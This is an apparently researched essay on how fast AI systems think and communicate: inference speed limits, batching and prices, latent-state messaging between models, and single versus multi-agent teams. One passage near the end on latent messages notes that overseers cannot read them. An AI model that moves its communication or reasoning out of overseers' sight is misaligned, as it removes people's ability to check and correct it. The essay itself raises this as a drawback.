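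Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, refine this calculation. They work at the chip designer Nvidia, and they add the time spent on arithmetic, on reading the KV cache and on waiting for messages between chips. The time for one token becomes

t = max(C, (W + K)/B) + E

where C is the time for the arithmetic, K is the size of the cache in bytes and E is the waiting time. The chips can do arithmetic while they read, so only the longer of the two counts. For a single user, C is tiny, and the chips use 1% or less of their main arithmetic capacity.

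Suppose the model in the example is working with a long document, and its cache adds 16 gigabytes to the data read for each token. Reading the full 116 gigabytes takes 1.81 milliseconds, which lowers the limit from 640 to about 550 tokens per second. The chips also have to combine their partial results. Davies and colleagues assume this happens three times per layer and takes 1.5 microseconds each time for large groups of chips. With 100 layers, this adds 0.45 milliseconds and lowers the speed to about 440 tokens per second.

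Faster memory shortens only part of the time each token takes, so its benefit is limited for the same reason that Amdahl's law limits a group of workers. In this example, memory four times as fast would raise the speed to about 1,100 tokens per second, 2.5 times the original speed, because the waiting time between chips would stay the same. With infinitely fast memory, the speed would be about 2,200 tokens per second.

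Adding chips has a similar effect. Davies and colleagues calculate that a model with 405 billion weights can generate at most 86 tokens per second on 8 chips, 290 on 32 and 776 on 128, so 16 times as many chips make it about nine times as fast. They expect better memory and chip designs to allow 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second even with very long texts, but think 10,000 would need smaller models, shorter texts or new methods that do more of the work in parallel.

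These calculations give the hardware's upper limit, and real systems fall short of it. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured models with 7 to 8 billion weights serving a single user. Nvidia's L4, a chip with fairly slow memory, used 81% of its memory speed, but the much faster H100 used only 27%. The H100 finished each small operation so quickly that it spent much of its time waiting for the computer's main processor to start the next one. This delay probably matters less for larger models, because each operation takes longer.

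### Why providers don't run models at full speed

After a chip reads a weight, it can apply that weight to many conversations in almost no extra time. Providers therefore process many conversations together, which is called batching. Each conversation still needs its own cache, so with n conversations the chips read W + nK bytes for every round of tokens.

The table applies this to the same example, with shorter conversations whose caches take up one gigabyte each. It assumes that the model uses all its weights for every token.

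| Customers served together | Tokens per second for each | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 493 | 493 |
| 10 | 461 | 4,610 |
| 100 | 280 | 28,000 |
| 1,000 | 57 | 57,000 |

Serving ten customers at once instead of one slows each of them very little and multiplies total output by nine. Going from 100 to 1,000 customers only doubles total output, and each customer waits five times as long for the same text. Models that use different weights for different tokens gain less from small batches, because ten customers may need ten different sets of weights.

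How fast a provider runs a model depends on who is waiting for the output. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) reports that services for people usually aim for 50 to 100 milliseconds per token, or 10 to 20 tokens per second. That is faster than most people read, so customers who only read the answers have little reason to pay for more speed. A model working through a long chain of reasoning could use the extra speed, but its owner has to value an early result enough to pay for a smaller batch. For long tasks that run without supervision, Anthropic recommends the standard speed over its more expensive fast mode. The cheapest way to run a million AI workers is to run each one slowly, which gives up much of their advantage in serial speed.

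### Getting more than one token per pass

Speculative decoding lets a large model write several tokens in one pass. A small, fast model first guesses the next few tokens. The large model then checks all the guesses in parallel, keeps those before the first one it rejects, and replaces that one with its own token. With the right acceptance rule, the text has exactly the same probability distribution as if the large model had written it alone.

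If the large model accepts each guess with probability a, and the small model makes k guesses at a time, the average number of tokens per pass is

(1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

If the small model guesses four tokens at a time and each guess has an 80% chance of acceptance, each cycle produces about 3.4 tokens on average. If each guess takes 5% as long as a pass of the large model, a cycle takes 1.2 times as long as an ordinary pass, so the text appears 2.8 times as fast. The method uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle, so it helps less when a large batch already uses that capacity. It also works best on predictable text, because the small model is more likely to guess wrong at the hard points of an argument.

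A diffusion language model starts with a block of blank or random tokens and improves the whole block over several rounds, instead of generating one token at a time. Mercury 2, a diffusion model, was the fastest model in *Comparison of Models* by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI services. It generated 939 tokens per second.

Tokens per second can overstate a diffusion model's serial speed. If the model fills in 256 tokens in 32 rounds, it goes through its layers 32 times in sequence, while an ordinary model would go through them 256 times. Using fewer rounds is an advantage when the tokens hardly depend on one another, as in a list of addresses. But in a calculation where each line depends on the one before, the diffusion model may need many more rounds or make mistakes.

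Specialised chips keep the weights in fast on-chip memory. Davies and colleagues model one that reads 117 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for an ordinary AI chip, but it holds only half a gigabyte, compared with 96. The 100-gigabyte model from the example would need about 200 of these chips to store its weights, and more for any cache. Another design is a single chip the size of a whole silicon wafer, with 11 gigabytes of memory. When users don't need high speed, both designs produce almost ten times less text than ordinary chips for the same power, so they suit a single urgent chain of reasoning much better than many routine jobs.

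### Speeds and prices in late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports a measured speed of 45 to 49 tokens per second for the OpenAI model of that name. OpenAI released the model in September 2026 and has since replaced it with GPT-6.2 Astra. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives a similar speed for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Artificial Analysis found speeds of up to 69 tokens per second for Anthropic's stronger model, Claude Fable 5.1.

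| Model | Tokens per second | Price per million output tokens | Output cost of an hour's writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 45–49 | $50 | about $8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53 | $25 | about $5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | up to 69 | $50 | about $12 |

Fable 5.2 followed in November at $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic says it writes up to 30% faster than its predecessor (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). That would be about 90 tokens per second. Its fast mode is up to 2.5 times as fast and costs twice as much per token. If both gains apply in full, it would write about 220 tokens per second, and the output alone would cost roughly $65 an hour.

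Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes this option as the same model in a faster configuration, which mainly speeds up writing rather than shortening the wait for the first token. The page doesn't explain the configuration, but smaller batches could account for the speedup. In the worked example, cutting the batch from 1,000 customers to 100 makes each customer's text appear five times as fast but halves the total output, so the provider would have to charge about twice as much per token.

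The writing speeds in the table are all well below the few hundred tokens per second that the memory calculation allows for a single user. Providers don't publish the size of their models, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from batching rather than larger models. But fast modes show that standard speeds are partly a commercial choice.

### Converting tokens into human thought

Dividing a model's speed by the 3.6 tokens per second of speech gives a simple ratio.

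| Case | Tokens per second | Multiple of speaking speed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69 | 19 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 in fast mode, at most | 220 | 61 |
| Memory limit in the worked example | 640 | 178 |
| Mercury 2 | 939 | 261 |

The ratio is between 13 and about 25 for leading models at standard speed. It is near 200 only for the theoretical limit and for an unusually fast kind of model.

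Speech may also be the wrong standard. Zheng and Meister put the rate of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second. If that rate also applies to thought, people think about as fast as they talk, and the ratios are roughly right. But in 1990 the psychologist Rodney Korba had people solve short verbal problems silently and then spell out what they had thought. He estimated that their inner speech, written out in full, ran at more than 4,000 words a minute. That is about 90 tokens per second, as fast as Fable 5.2 at its standard speed. The estimate depends on how fully people expand their thoughts afterwards, and it probably includes ideas they hadn't put into words while thinking. Even so, it shows that the comparison depends heavily on what counts as a thought.

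A token can represent more or less thinking than a spoken word, depending on the task, so no single rate converts one to the other. A strong chess player may reject a move at a glance, while a language model may need several hundred tokens to work out why the move loses. At 50 tokens per second, 300 tokens take six seconds, so the person is faster. But the model can write 500 lines of standard code without stopping, while a programmer has to look things up and type.

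### Time taken on whole tasks

Measuring how long each side takes to finish the same task avoids the problem of converting tokens. If a person needs a time P, and the AI system writes n tokens at v tokens per second and spends a time R waiting for its tools, the speedup is

P / (n/v + R)

Suppose a task takes a person eight hours. An AI system doing the same task writes 200,000 tokens at 50 per second, which takes 4,000 seconds, and waits another 1,000 seconds for programs to run and pages to load. It finishes in 83 minutes, 5.8 times as fast as the person, although it writes 14 times as fast as people talk. Doubling its writing speed would make it 9.6 times as fast as the person. Even if writing took no time, it would be only 29 times as fast, because it would still wait 1,000 seconds for the programs and pages.

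Errors reduce the speedup further. If each attempt succeeds half the time and a test immediately identifies the failures, the system needs two attempts on average, and the speedup in the example drops from 5.8 to 2.9. If a person has to check the work, the time spent checking also lowers the speedup.

Published figures show how much n varies. GPT-6 Astra has five effort settings, which control how long it thinks. Its writing speed hardly changes between them, but its average time per task on Artificial Analysis's set of tests rises from 3.1 minutes at the lowest setting to 19.2 at the highest, while its score rises from 43 to 57. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 65 but took 45 minutes per task and more than four minutes to produce its first token. Fable 5.2 wrote faster than GPT-6 Astra but took more than twice as long per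 task as Astra at its highest setting, because it wrote about five times as much.

Artificial Analysis calculates these times by dividing the number of output tokens by the writing speed, so they don't fully reflect how long the model would wait for tools in practice. OpenAI has published times that include simulated delays of this kind for tasks on a desktop computer. GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. An AI system's speed also depends on the software around the model. OpenAI sped up the software its models use to operate a computer, and on another set of tasks, the new model and software together finished 1.9 times as fast as the previous combination.

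All these figures compare AI models with one another. In one of the few timed comparisons with people, in late 2024, the research group METR gave machine-learning engineering problems to human experts and AI agents. The agents produced and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts. With two hours each, the best agents scored four times as high, but with eight hours the experts were slightly ahead because they made better use of the extra time. Making ten times as many attempts per hour therefore need not produce ten times as much progress. Current models are far stronger and would probably keep their lead for much longer.

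### Is fifty times human speed realistic?

Forecasts of how AI might accelerate AI research often assume AI workers 50 times as fast as people. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a company with 200,000 AI researchers, each as good as the best human researcher and 50 times as fast. They take these numbers from the scenario *AI 2027*, and Greenblatt reaches similar ones independently.

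According to a footnote, the 50 includes a factor of 3 for working around the clock, which corresponds to a person who works 56 of the 168 hours in a week. Dividing 50 by 3 gives a speed of about 17 times a person's during the hours when both are working. That figure also includes some gain from better coordination and from handing easy subtasks to weaker, faster models, so the serial speed that the forecast requires is lower.

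Working around the clock shortens a chain of dependent steps. A person who works 56 hours a week needs about 18 weeks to do a thousand hours of thinking, while an AI system that thinks at the same speed around the clock needs about six. A group of people can get much of this benefit by working in three shifts, as hospitals do, but they lose some information at each handover. Working in shifts also cannot match a mind that thinks 17 times as fast as a person in each hour.

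Seventeen times speaking speed is about 60 tokens per second, which leading models already reach or come close to. A figure of 50 therefore looks reasonable on this simple measure, but it holds only if each written token advances the work as much as a spoken one and no time is lost on tools or failed attempts. If the AI system instead needs twice as many tokens and spends as long waiting for tools as it does writing, the figure falls to 12.5. Raising the writing speed to 220 tokens per second would increase it to about 20, but no writing speed could raise it above 25 unless the tools also got faster.

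Hardware is a smaller obstacle. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that one of these fast researchers would run on about ten H100 chips. Each H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes per second, so ten chips generating 60 tokens per second could read up to 560 gigabytes per token. That is enough for a very large model, even if the chips achieve only half their rated speed. If the researcher had to generate ten times as many tokens to make the same progress, the limit would fall to 56 gigabytes per token, and the model would have to be much smaller or run on more chips.

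Greenblatt and Lifland accept that the first AI systems able to do this research may be fewer and slower, because they may need a great deal of computation per problem. They expect speed and numbers to rise quickly afterwards as costs fall. Fable 5.2's 45 minutes per task is consistent with the first systems being slow. For late 2026, a speedup of roughly 5 to 20 on work that a model can do reliably is easier to defend than 50, and about a factor of 3 of that comes from working through nights and weekends.

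## How much information can move inside one AI system

Leading AI models complete whole tasks perhaps 5 to 20 times as fast as people. In theory, their advantage in bandwidth looks far larger, because the numbers that pass between a model's layers can hold thousands of times as much information as the words it writes. The benefit depends on how much of that capacity holds useful information, and on whether separate models can share that information.

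### Tokens, hidden states and the KV cache

If a model's vocabulary has V entries, a token carries at most log₂ V bits, which is 16.6 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000. At Shannon's estimate of one bit per character, a typical token of ordinary English carries only about four bits.

A hidden state of d numbers with b bits each can hold d × b bits. For 8,192 numbers at 16 bits, that is 131,072 bits. The KV cache is larger still, because it has keys and values for every layer. For each token it takes up

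2 × L × g × h × b bits

where L is the number of layers, g is the number of separate sets of keys and values at each layer, and h is the number of entries in each key or value. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers with 8 sets each and 128 entries per key or value. At 16 bits per entry, its cache comes to about 2.6 million bits, or 328 kilobytes, per token.

| What passes | Bits, at most | Multiple of one token |
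|---|---|---|
| One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 16.6 | 1 |
| One hidden state of 8,192 numbers | 131,072 | 7,900 |
| KV cache for one token | 2,621,440 | 158,000 |

*Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of ways for models to exchange internal states, estimates the size of a token at 15 to 17 bits and that of a hidden state at more than 40,000 bits. The second figure is low, because the survey assumes a hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 32 bits each, which is 131,072 bits.

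A model reads its whole cache to generate each new token. With 10,000 tokens of context, a cache of this kind is 3.3 gigabytes. At 50 tokens per second, the model reads about 1.3 trillion bits per second from the cache, about 34 billion times the 39 bits per second that speech carries.

### Why capacity overstates useful information

That ratio compares an estimate of the information in spoken words with the storage space the cache occupies, which are different kinds of measurement. A standard digital telephone line uses 64,000 bits per second to carry the same speech, and most of those bits describe details of the sound that don't affect what the listener learns. Most of the bits in a model's internal numbers may be just as unnecessary.

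*What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* found that four agents passing hidden states to one another effectively leave most of the available space unused. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) found that a trained channel between models that handle both images and text relied on a small set of recurring features.

A model computes its hidden states and cache from the text in its context by a fixed procedure. A second copy of the same model can recompute them from the same text, so they contain no information beyond the text and the shared weights. Sending them can only save the second copy some computation.

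Sending the cache instead of the text may save little time. Suppose one copy has written 10,000 tokens of reasoning that another copy needs. Sending the 3.3-gigabyte cache over a link that carries 50 gigabytes per second takes 0.07 seconds. The text is only about 40 kilobytes, and a model as fast as Claude Sonnet 5 reads it in about 0.13 seconds. A person would need half an hour to read the same text and would still interpret it differently from its author. Copies of one model therefore have a large advantage over people even when they exchange only text, as long as they pass on the full record rather than a short summary.

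If the sender and receiver are different models, the receiver can't rebuild the sender's internal states from the text, because its weights are different. Sending those states directly might therefore give it information it could not have worked out from the text.

### Reasoning without words

Even a single model has an internal bottleneck. Information moves up through the layers, and the cache carries it from earlier tokens to later ones, but it can't move back down. If a conclusion first appears at layer 70 of 80, the lower layers can use it only after the model has written it as a token. Everything a model works out over a long chain of thought has to pass through this bottleneck at 17 bits or less per token. Ten thousand tokens can hold at most 166,000 bits, which is little more than one hidden state holds.

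Latent reasoning is meant to let more information pass from one step of a model's reasoning to the next. In 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced Coconut, a method that feeds the model's last hidden state back in as its next input instead of choosing a token. They started training with written solutions and gradually replaced the written steps with hidden states, so that the model learned to reason without writing those steps out.

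On logic puzzles that required searching a network of facts, a small model trained with Coconut got 97.0% right, compared with 77.5% for the same model with a written chain of thought. A hidden state can represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a token usually commits the model to one. This helps with problems where a short written chain of thought has to guess which step to take next. On school mathematics, however, Coconut scored 34.1%, against 42.9% for written reasoning.

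With Coconut, the model still has to finish one pass through its layers before it starts the next, so any gain in speed comes from needing fewer passes. Training is also slower, because the model can no longer process all the steps of a known solution in parallel.

### Sending internal states to another model

The same idea works between models. *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, by Ramesh and Li, describes an early method that pauses the receiving model partway through its layers, combines its internal numbers with the sender's and lets it continue. The paper reports improvements of up to 27% over communicating in text, with less than a quarter of the computation.

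*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Interlat. The sender writes a plan, and the program collects the last hidden state behind each token. A small trained adapter rescales these states, and the receiver takes them in where it would otherwise read the words of the plan. In simulated household tasks, a receiver with 7 billion weights completed 70.5% of the familiar tasks, compared with 67.1% for a model trained on the written plans. The usual set has 140 familiar tasks, so the difference is about five tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the difference was half a percentage point. In competition mathematics, the model trained on text scored higher, 38.4% to 36.9%, although Interlat did slightly better on the hardest problems.

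Interlat's messages were also highly compressible. Du and colleagues trained a sender to produce 8 hidden states in place of the full message, which was more than fifty times as long. The receiver still completed 66.4% of the familiar tasks, and the time to produce a message fell from 9.2 seconds to 0.2. For tasks like these, the time saved is more impressive than the gain in accuracy.

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, by Zou, Yang and colleagues, describes LatentMAS, a method that requires no training. Each agent reasons by feeding its hidden states back in as input, much as in Coconut, then passes its KV cache to the next agent as working memory. The paper reports that LatentMAS teams are more accurate than teams that communicate by text, generate far fewer tokens and finish much faster.

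Cache-to-Cache, which Tianyu Fu and colleagues introduced in 2025, connects two different models that have read the same question. A trained network translates the sender's cache into the receiver's format and blends it with the receiver's own cache, using learned switches to choose which layers to blend. *Latent Cache Flow* argues that this translator is large and expensive to train. The translator also works token by token, so both models must read identical text, whereas agents usually communicate because they have different information.

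### Does the receiver use the message?

A better score does not prove that the receiver used what the sender worked out. Training the connection may have improved the receiver, or the extra input may have given it more room to compute. Researchers can test this by giving the receiver a message that the sender produced for a different question. If U is the score in each condition, the total gain splits into two parts:

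U(right message) − U(no message) = [U(wrong message) − U(no message)] + [U(right message) − U(wrong message)]

The first bracket is the effect any message from the same source would have, and only the second depends on the message's content for the given question. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) applied this test to LatentMAS with two sizes of the open model Qwen3. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

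| Problems and model | Total gain | Effect of a wrong message | Effect of the right content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, 4 billion weights | +15.0 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
| Competition mathematics, 8 billion weights | +10.0 | +8.1 | +1.9 |
| School mathematics, 4 billion weights | −1.0 | −6.2 | +5.2 |
| School mathematics, 8 billion weights | +1.7 | +4.0 | −2.3 |

More than half of the gain in competition mathematics remained when the message was swapped for one about another competition problem. Such a message may still prepare the receiver for that kind of mathematics in general, or prompt it to work more carefully. The samples were small, with 60 competition problems for one model and 40 for the other, so it is uncertain exactly how much of the gain depended on the message's content. The estimate is 6.7 points, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 12.5.

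Zhang and Emu also had the receiver write a latent message to itself, using the same amount of computation. On school mathematics, the smaller model scored two points higher with its own message than with the sender's, though chance could explain the difference. So a second agent isn't always needed to produce useful content.

Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-KV*, found an even weaker link between message and answer. They tested Cache-to-Cache on three sets of questions and LatentMAS on two. Communication added up to 15.4 points to the receiver's score, but replacing a wrong message with the right one never added more than 0.6. Better senders hardly helped either. In the Cache-to-Cache tests, the strongest sender scored 30 points higher than the weakest on its own, but using it instead of the weakest raised the combined system's score by only 3.5.

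For Cache-to-Cache, the likely reason is that the sender transmits its internal states from reading the question, which the receiver has already read. Wu and colleagues had the sender draft an answer first and sent the cache from the draft. They then trained the connection in stages, first by having the receiver reproduce a text from the text's cache alone.

This time the content of the message mattered. A receiver with half a billion weights scored 37.5% on general-knowledge questions by itself, 78.0% with the right message from a model of 8 billion weights, and 36.4% with a wrong one. It scored 72.1% when it received the same draft as text. The larger model scored 75.0% on its own, so most of the improvement came from passing a strong model's answer to a weak one. The lead over text is also partly due to training, since only the latent connection was trained.

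A better test of communication gives each model part of the evidence. When Wu and colleagues did this with questions that require combining facts from two documents, the same pair of models scored 42.5% with latent messages and 34.6% with text. But a wide channel doesn't help if the sender has little useful information to send. With a weak sender of 0.6 billion weights, latent messages reduced the receiver's score from 32.3% to 21.9%.

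Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, split the evidence between two diffusion models. Each message contained four lists of 128 numbers, or 8,192 bits in total. On science questions, the receiving model got 72.6% right with no message, 80.8% with the right messages and 46.8% with wrong ones. These differences show that it used the content of the messages.

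Gazzaev and colleagues also tested a small version of pointer chasing. One model had the number of a slot, from one to ten, and the other had a table with a code for each slot. The first model had to send the slot number and get the code back. The pair succeeded every time with an exchange in each direction, but only 10.8% of the time with a single exchange at the end. Latent messages don't remove the need to do steps in order. The slot number needed only log₂ 10, or about 3.3, of the message's 8,192 bits, and a single written digit could have carried it. They did not compare their channel with text.

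### Why models can't simply swap memories

Bostrom expected digital minds to need a standard format before they could exchange memories, and experiments on current models support this. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (Deng, Liu and Zhu, 2026) tested whether a model could pick up a single fact from another model's internal state. The sender read a full passage, while the receiver read the same passage with the answer blanked out. The receiver answered 18% of the questions without help and 66.5% when given the full passage.

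In most of the experiments, sender and receiver were copies of the same model. Adding the sender's cache alongside the receiver's own raised accuracy to 55.5% with no training. After some training of the receiver, accuracy reached 69.5%, which is not reliably different from reading the passage. When Deng and colleagues replaced parts of the receiver's cache, no method clearly beat giving it no help. Accuracy fell to zero when they swapped the receiver's keys for the most similar ones it had produced on other texts.

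The explanation they offer lies in how a model uses keys. It gives every earlier token a score sᵢ according to how well the token's key fits what the model is looking for, and turns the scores into weights:

weight of token i = e^(sᵢ) / Σ e^(sⱼ)

The weights add up to one, so giving one token more weight leaves less for the others. If two tokens score 10 and 8, the first gets 88% of their combined weight and the second gets 12%. If a slight change to the keys swaps these scores, the weights swap too, and the model takes most of its information from the wrong token.

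Hidden states don't face this competition when they enter a layer, and they can replace the receiver's own. Replacing the receiver's states at the blanked-out words raised accuracy from 20% to 56.7%, compared with 74.2% for reading the passage. But the researchers specified exactly where in the text to insert the new states, and they tried several layers. Agents working by themselves would have to find the right place.

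Sharing failed between different model families. When the sender was GPT-Neo, an older model from another developer, the best result was 8%, no better than when the sender's passage also lacked the answer. Sharing could also fail between closely related models. In a harder version with four senders, only one of which had the answer in its passage, the trained connection worked with a version of the receiver tuned to follow instructions but failed with a version tuned for programming, although the two models' caches had a similarity score of 0.993 out of 1.

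More training can at least partly overcome this. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, trained a translator for 30,000 steps to turn a sender's cache into the one the receiver would have produced from the same text, then tuned it on actual tasks. It worked between Qwen3 models of three sizes and from a Mistral model to a Qwen3 model. Deng and colleagues fitted their translation between families on only 40 examples, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Wu and colleagues also connected two families, using a Llama sender and a Qwen receiver.

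Chen and colleagues found that the amount of cache a receiver needs depends on what is already in its input. They divided the cache of a 4-billion-weight model into 288 groups and passed some or all of them to a copy of the same model. When the receiver also had the question, it scored 88.3% on school mathematics with 10 groups and 91.7% with all 288. When it had only the cache, accuracy stayed low even with 150 groups. Because a receiver that already has the question needs little from the message, the tests with private information are better evidence about bandwidth.

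In one such test, two senders each read a document before anyone had asked a question, and a third model later had to combine what they had read. The third model gave exactly the right answer 56.0% of the time with translated caches, but only 35.9% of the time with the raw text of every document. The raw text contained all the evidence, so the 20-point gain can't come from information missing from the text. The most likely source is that Chen and colleagues trained the latent connection on this task.

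Each ordered pair of different models needs its own translator in this approach, so ten models would need 90. Copies of one model need none, which gives a developer a reason to build a large system from copies. However, copies probably share blind spots.

In *Latent Communication Between Language Model Agents*, Wenzel (2026) hypothesized that text can't express everything a model represents. Converting a message to text and reading it back destroyed 88% of the features that the analysis could identify in the sender's internal state. But latent messages did no better than text on tasks that required matching concepts across languages, and adding them to text did not help. Wenzel concluded that the lost features mostly concerned the form of the words and not their meaning. As Wenzel notes, the tasks may also have been too simple to need a richer channel.

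These experiments show that latent messages can carry useful content between models, but the gains are far smaller than the thousandfold difference in capacity. The more careful comparisons favour latent messages over text by a few points or find a tie. Most of the models had 14 billion weights or fewer, and the tasks took seconds or minutes. Nobody has shown how much latent communication would help the strongest models on research that takes weeks, where a summary could leave out far more.

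Another drawback of latent messages is that the people in charge of the system can't read them. Xie and Alanwar note that bystanders can follow a shared language, and that many safety researchers want models to keep reasoning in words for this reason. Liu suggests that agents use latent messages for intermediate steps and text wherever people need to check the result. On present evidence, requiring agents to use text reduces speed somewhat but accuracy only a little.

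### How large can one mind be?

The parts of a single running instance of a model learned to work together during training, so they can exchange information without translating it. The bandwidth argument is therefore strongest for one large instance, and hardware limits how large that instance can be.

Bandwidth falls with distance from the chip. In Nvidia's GB200 system, which puts 72 chips in a rack, each chip reads about 8,000 gigabytes per second from its own memory, but sends about 900 to other chips in the rack and about 50 to the rest of the data centre. Links between data centres vary, but if 100,000 chips share one that carries 100 terabits per second, each gets about 0.1 gigabytes per second. The table shows how long one chip would need to move the 3.3-gigabyte cache from the earlier example, and the minimum delay due to distance.

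| Connection | Time to move the cache | Least delay from distance |
|---|---|---|
| A chip and its own memory | 0.4 milliseconds | under a nanosecond |
| Chips in one rack, 2 metres apart | 4 milliseconds | 10 nanoseconds |
| Racks 200 metres apart | 66 milliseconds | 1 microsecond |
| Data centres 1,000 kilometres apart | 26 seconds | 5 milliseconds |

The delays are based on a signal speed of about 200,000 kilometres per second, the speed of light in glass fibre. Real delays inside a building are much longer, because chips and switches take time to handle each message.

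A hidden state is only 16 kilobytes, so even a slow link can carry one quickly. The speed of a single chain of thought depends more on how often the parts have to wait for each other. If chips combine their results three times per layer, as in the earlier calculation of writing speed, a model with 100 layers needs 300 exchanges per token. With the chips 1 kilometre apart, travel time alone would limit the model to about 670 tokens per second. At 100 kilometres, the limit would be about 7 tokens per second.

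Engineers can avoid most of these exchanges by putting the first 50 layers at one site and the other 50 at another. Each token then needs only one trip in each direction, so two sites 1,000 kilometres apart could in principle produce 100 tokens per second. But the second site can't work on this chain of thought until the first has finished its layers, so splitting a model this way makes room for more weights but doesn't speed up the chain.

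The faster a mind works, the smaller it has to be. If its parts exchange results n times per second, and each exchange must arrive before the next begins, they can be at most

200,000 km / n

apart. A machine that worked at the brain's pace of about 100 rounds per second could stretch over 2,000 kilometres. At a million times that pace, the speedup that Yudkowsky argues physics allows, its parts would have to fit within 2 metres. A larger system could still run that fast in places, but its distant parts would have to work for long periods without hearing from one another, much as separate people do.

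Memory sets another limit. The 72 chips in a rack share about 13 terabytes. If a model's weights take up one terabyte, the rest can hold the cache for about 37 million tokens, at 328 kilobytes per token. Reading all 13 terabytes for every new token would limit the model to about 44 tokens per second. Many newer designs have smaller caches or read only part of them, so they can hold more tokens or generate them faster.

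A thousand people who each write 1,000 words a day produce about 1.3 million tokens a day. A context window of one million tokens can't hold one day of their output. A window of 37 million tokens could hold about four weeks of it, which is far more than any person could read in that time.

Holding text in context is also easier than using it well. The weights in attention add up to one, so a relevant token tends to get less weight in a longer text. Suppose its score is 10 points higher than that of every other token. It gets 69% of the weight among 10,000 other tokens, but only 2% among a million. A model can learn to avoid this dilution by separating the scores more sharply or searching in several steps.

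Finding relevant information in long texts has been a real weakness of language models. In a 2025 test called NoLiMa, models had to find a relevant sentence that shared few words with the question. GPT-4o, then a leading model, scored 99.3% on short texts and 69.7% on texts of 32,000 tokens. Current models probably do much better at that length, but they also work with far longer texts. When a project involves more information than one instance can use well, the system has to summarise, look things up as it goes or divide the work among copies. It can lose information at each of these steps, as a group of people can.

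## How teams of AI agents compare with single agents

When a project is too large for one instance of a model, a developer can divide it among several copies. Unlike the members of most human committees, the copies have all had the same training, use words in much the same way and don't compete for promotion. If they still work together badly, the cause is probably dividing the work and passing on results, which human committees also have to do.

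### What a message can carry

The strongest theoretical case for a single agent rests on the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. Let Y be the right answer to a question, and let C be everything an agent has read and worked out so far. The agent computes a message M from C and sends it to a colleague who sees nothing else. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I(Y; X) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. Suppose a case file proves which of eight equally likely suspects committed a crime. The file holds three bits about the answer, because 2³ is 8. If an agent reads the file and reports only that the culprit is left-handed, which fits four of the suspects, the message holds one bit. A colleague who has only the message will name the right person one time in four.

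*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) applies this to teams of language models. An agent with the whole context could write any message a colleague would receive, then do whatever the colleague would have done with it. Its lowest achievable error rate therefore can't be higher than the colleague's. Yudkowsky's argument that a fast processor can imitate several slow ones has the same form.

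The proof compares the best possible use of the context with the best possible use of the message, but real models fall short of that with long texts, as GPT-4o did in the NoLiMa test. The inequality guarantees that neither the message nor the part of the context that a model effectively uses holds more about the answer than the full context does, but it doesn't show which of the two holds more. If one agent overlooks the crucial page of a 500-page file, ten agents that read 50 pages each and report what they find may do better. Tran and Kiela accept this, and predict that teams will catch up as contexts become longer or noisier.

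The argument also assumes that one agent could have the whole context, which is false when ten agents each read a million tokens and no context window can hold ten million. And it measures only information, not the work of extracting it. The statement of a mathematical conjecture already determines whether the conjecture is true, so a colleague's proof adds no information in the theorem's sense, but it may save years of work. The inequality therefore can't show that one agent will solve a hard problem sooner than a team.

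### Equal budgets

Teams usually generate more text than single agents, so a team's better score may only reflect more computation. Tran and Kiela controlled for this by giving both the same limit on thinking tokens, which a model writes before its final answer. They tested Qwen3-30B, a DeepSeek model with 70 billion weights, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro on questions that required linking facts, for example by finding the birthplace of a book's author and then the river that runs through it.

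There were five team designs. In the sequential one, a planner split the question into steps, each worker got an equal share of the budget and passed its result to the next, and a final agent wrote the answer. In the other four, the agents worked on separate subtasks, took different roles, debated, or answered independently and let a judge choose. The table averages the results over the four models and two sets of questions.

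| Design | Correct with 100 thinking tokens | Correct with 500 thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 29.0% | 39.0% |
| Sequential team | 36.4% | 37.6% |
| Separate subtasks | 32.2% | 34.2% |
| Different roles | 36.3% | 36.5% |
| Debate | 37.0% | 38.0% |
| Independent answers and a judge | 28.0% | 31.0% |

A budget of 100 tokens is too small for useful reasoning. Teams did better at that budget, probably because their members also write answers to one another, which don't count as thinking. Tran and Kiela report that at every larger budget, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best, and that it used far fewer thinking tokens than the teams.

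The lead at 500 tokens is small and varies by model. On one set of questions, the DeepSeek model scored 38.3% alone and 33.2% as a sequential team. On the other set, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.0% alone and 66.0% as a team. But Gemini's budgets were probably not equal in practice, because a single call tended to stop thinking well before its limit, while a team made several calls and produced more visible thinking in total.

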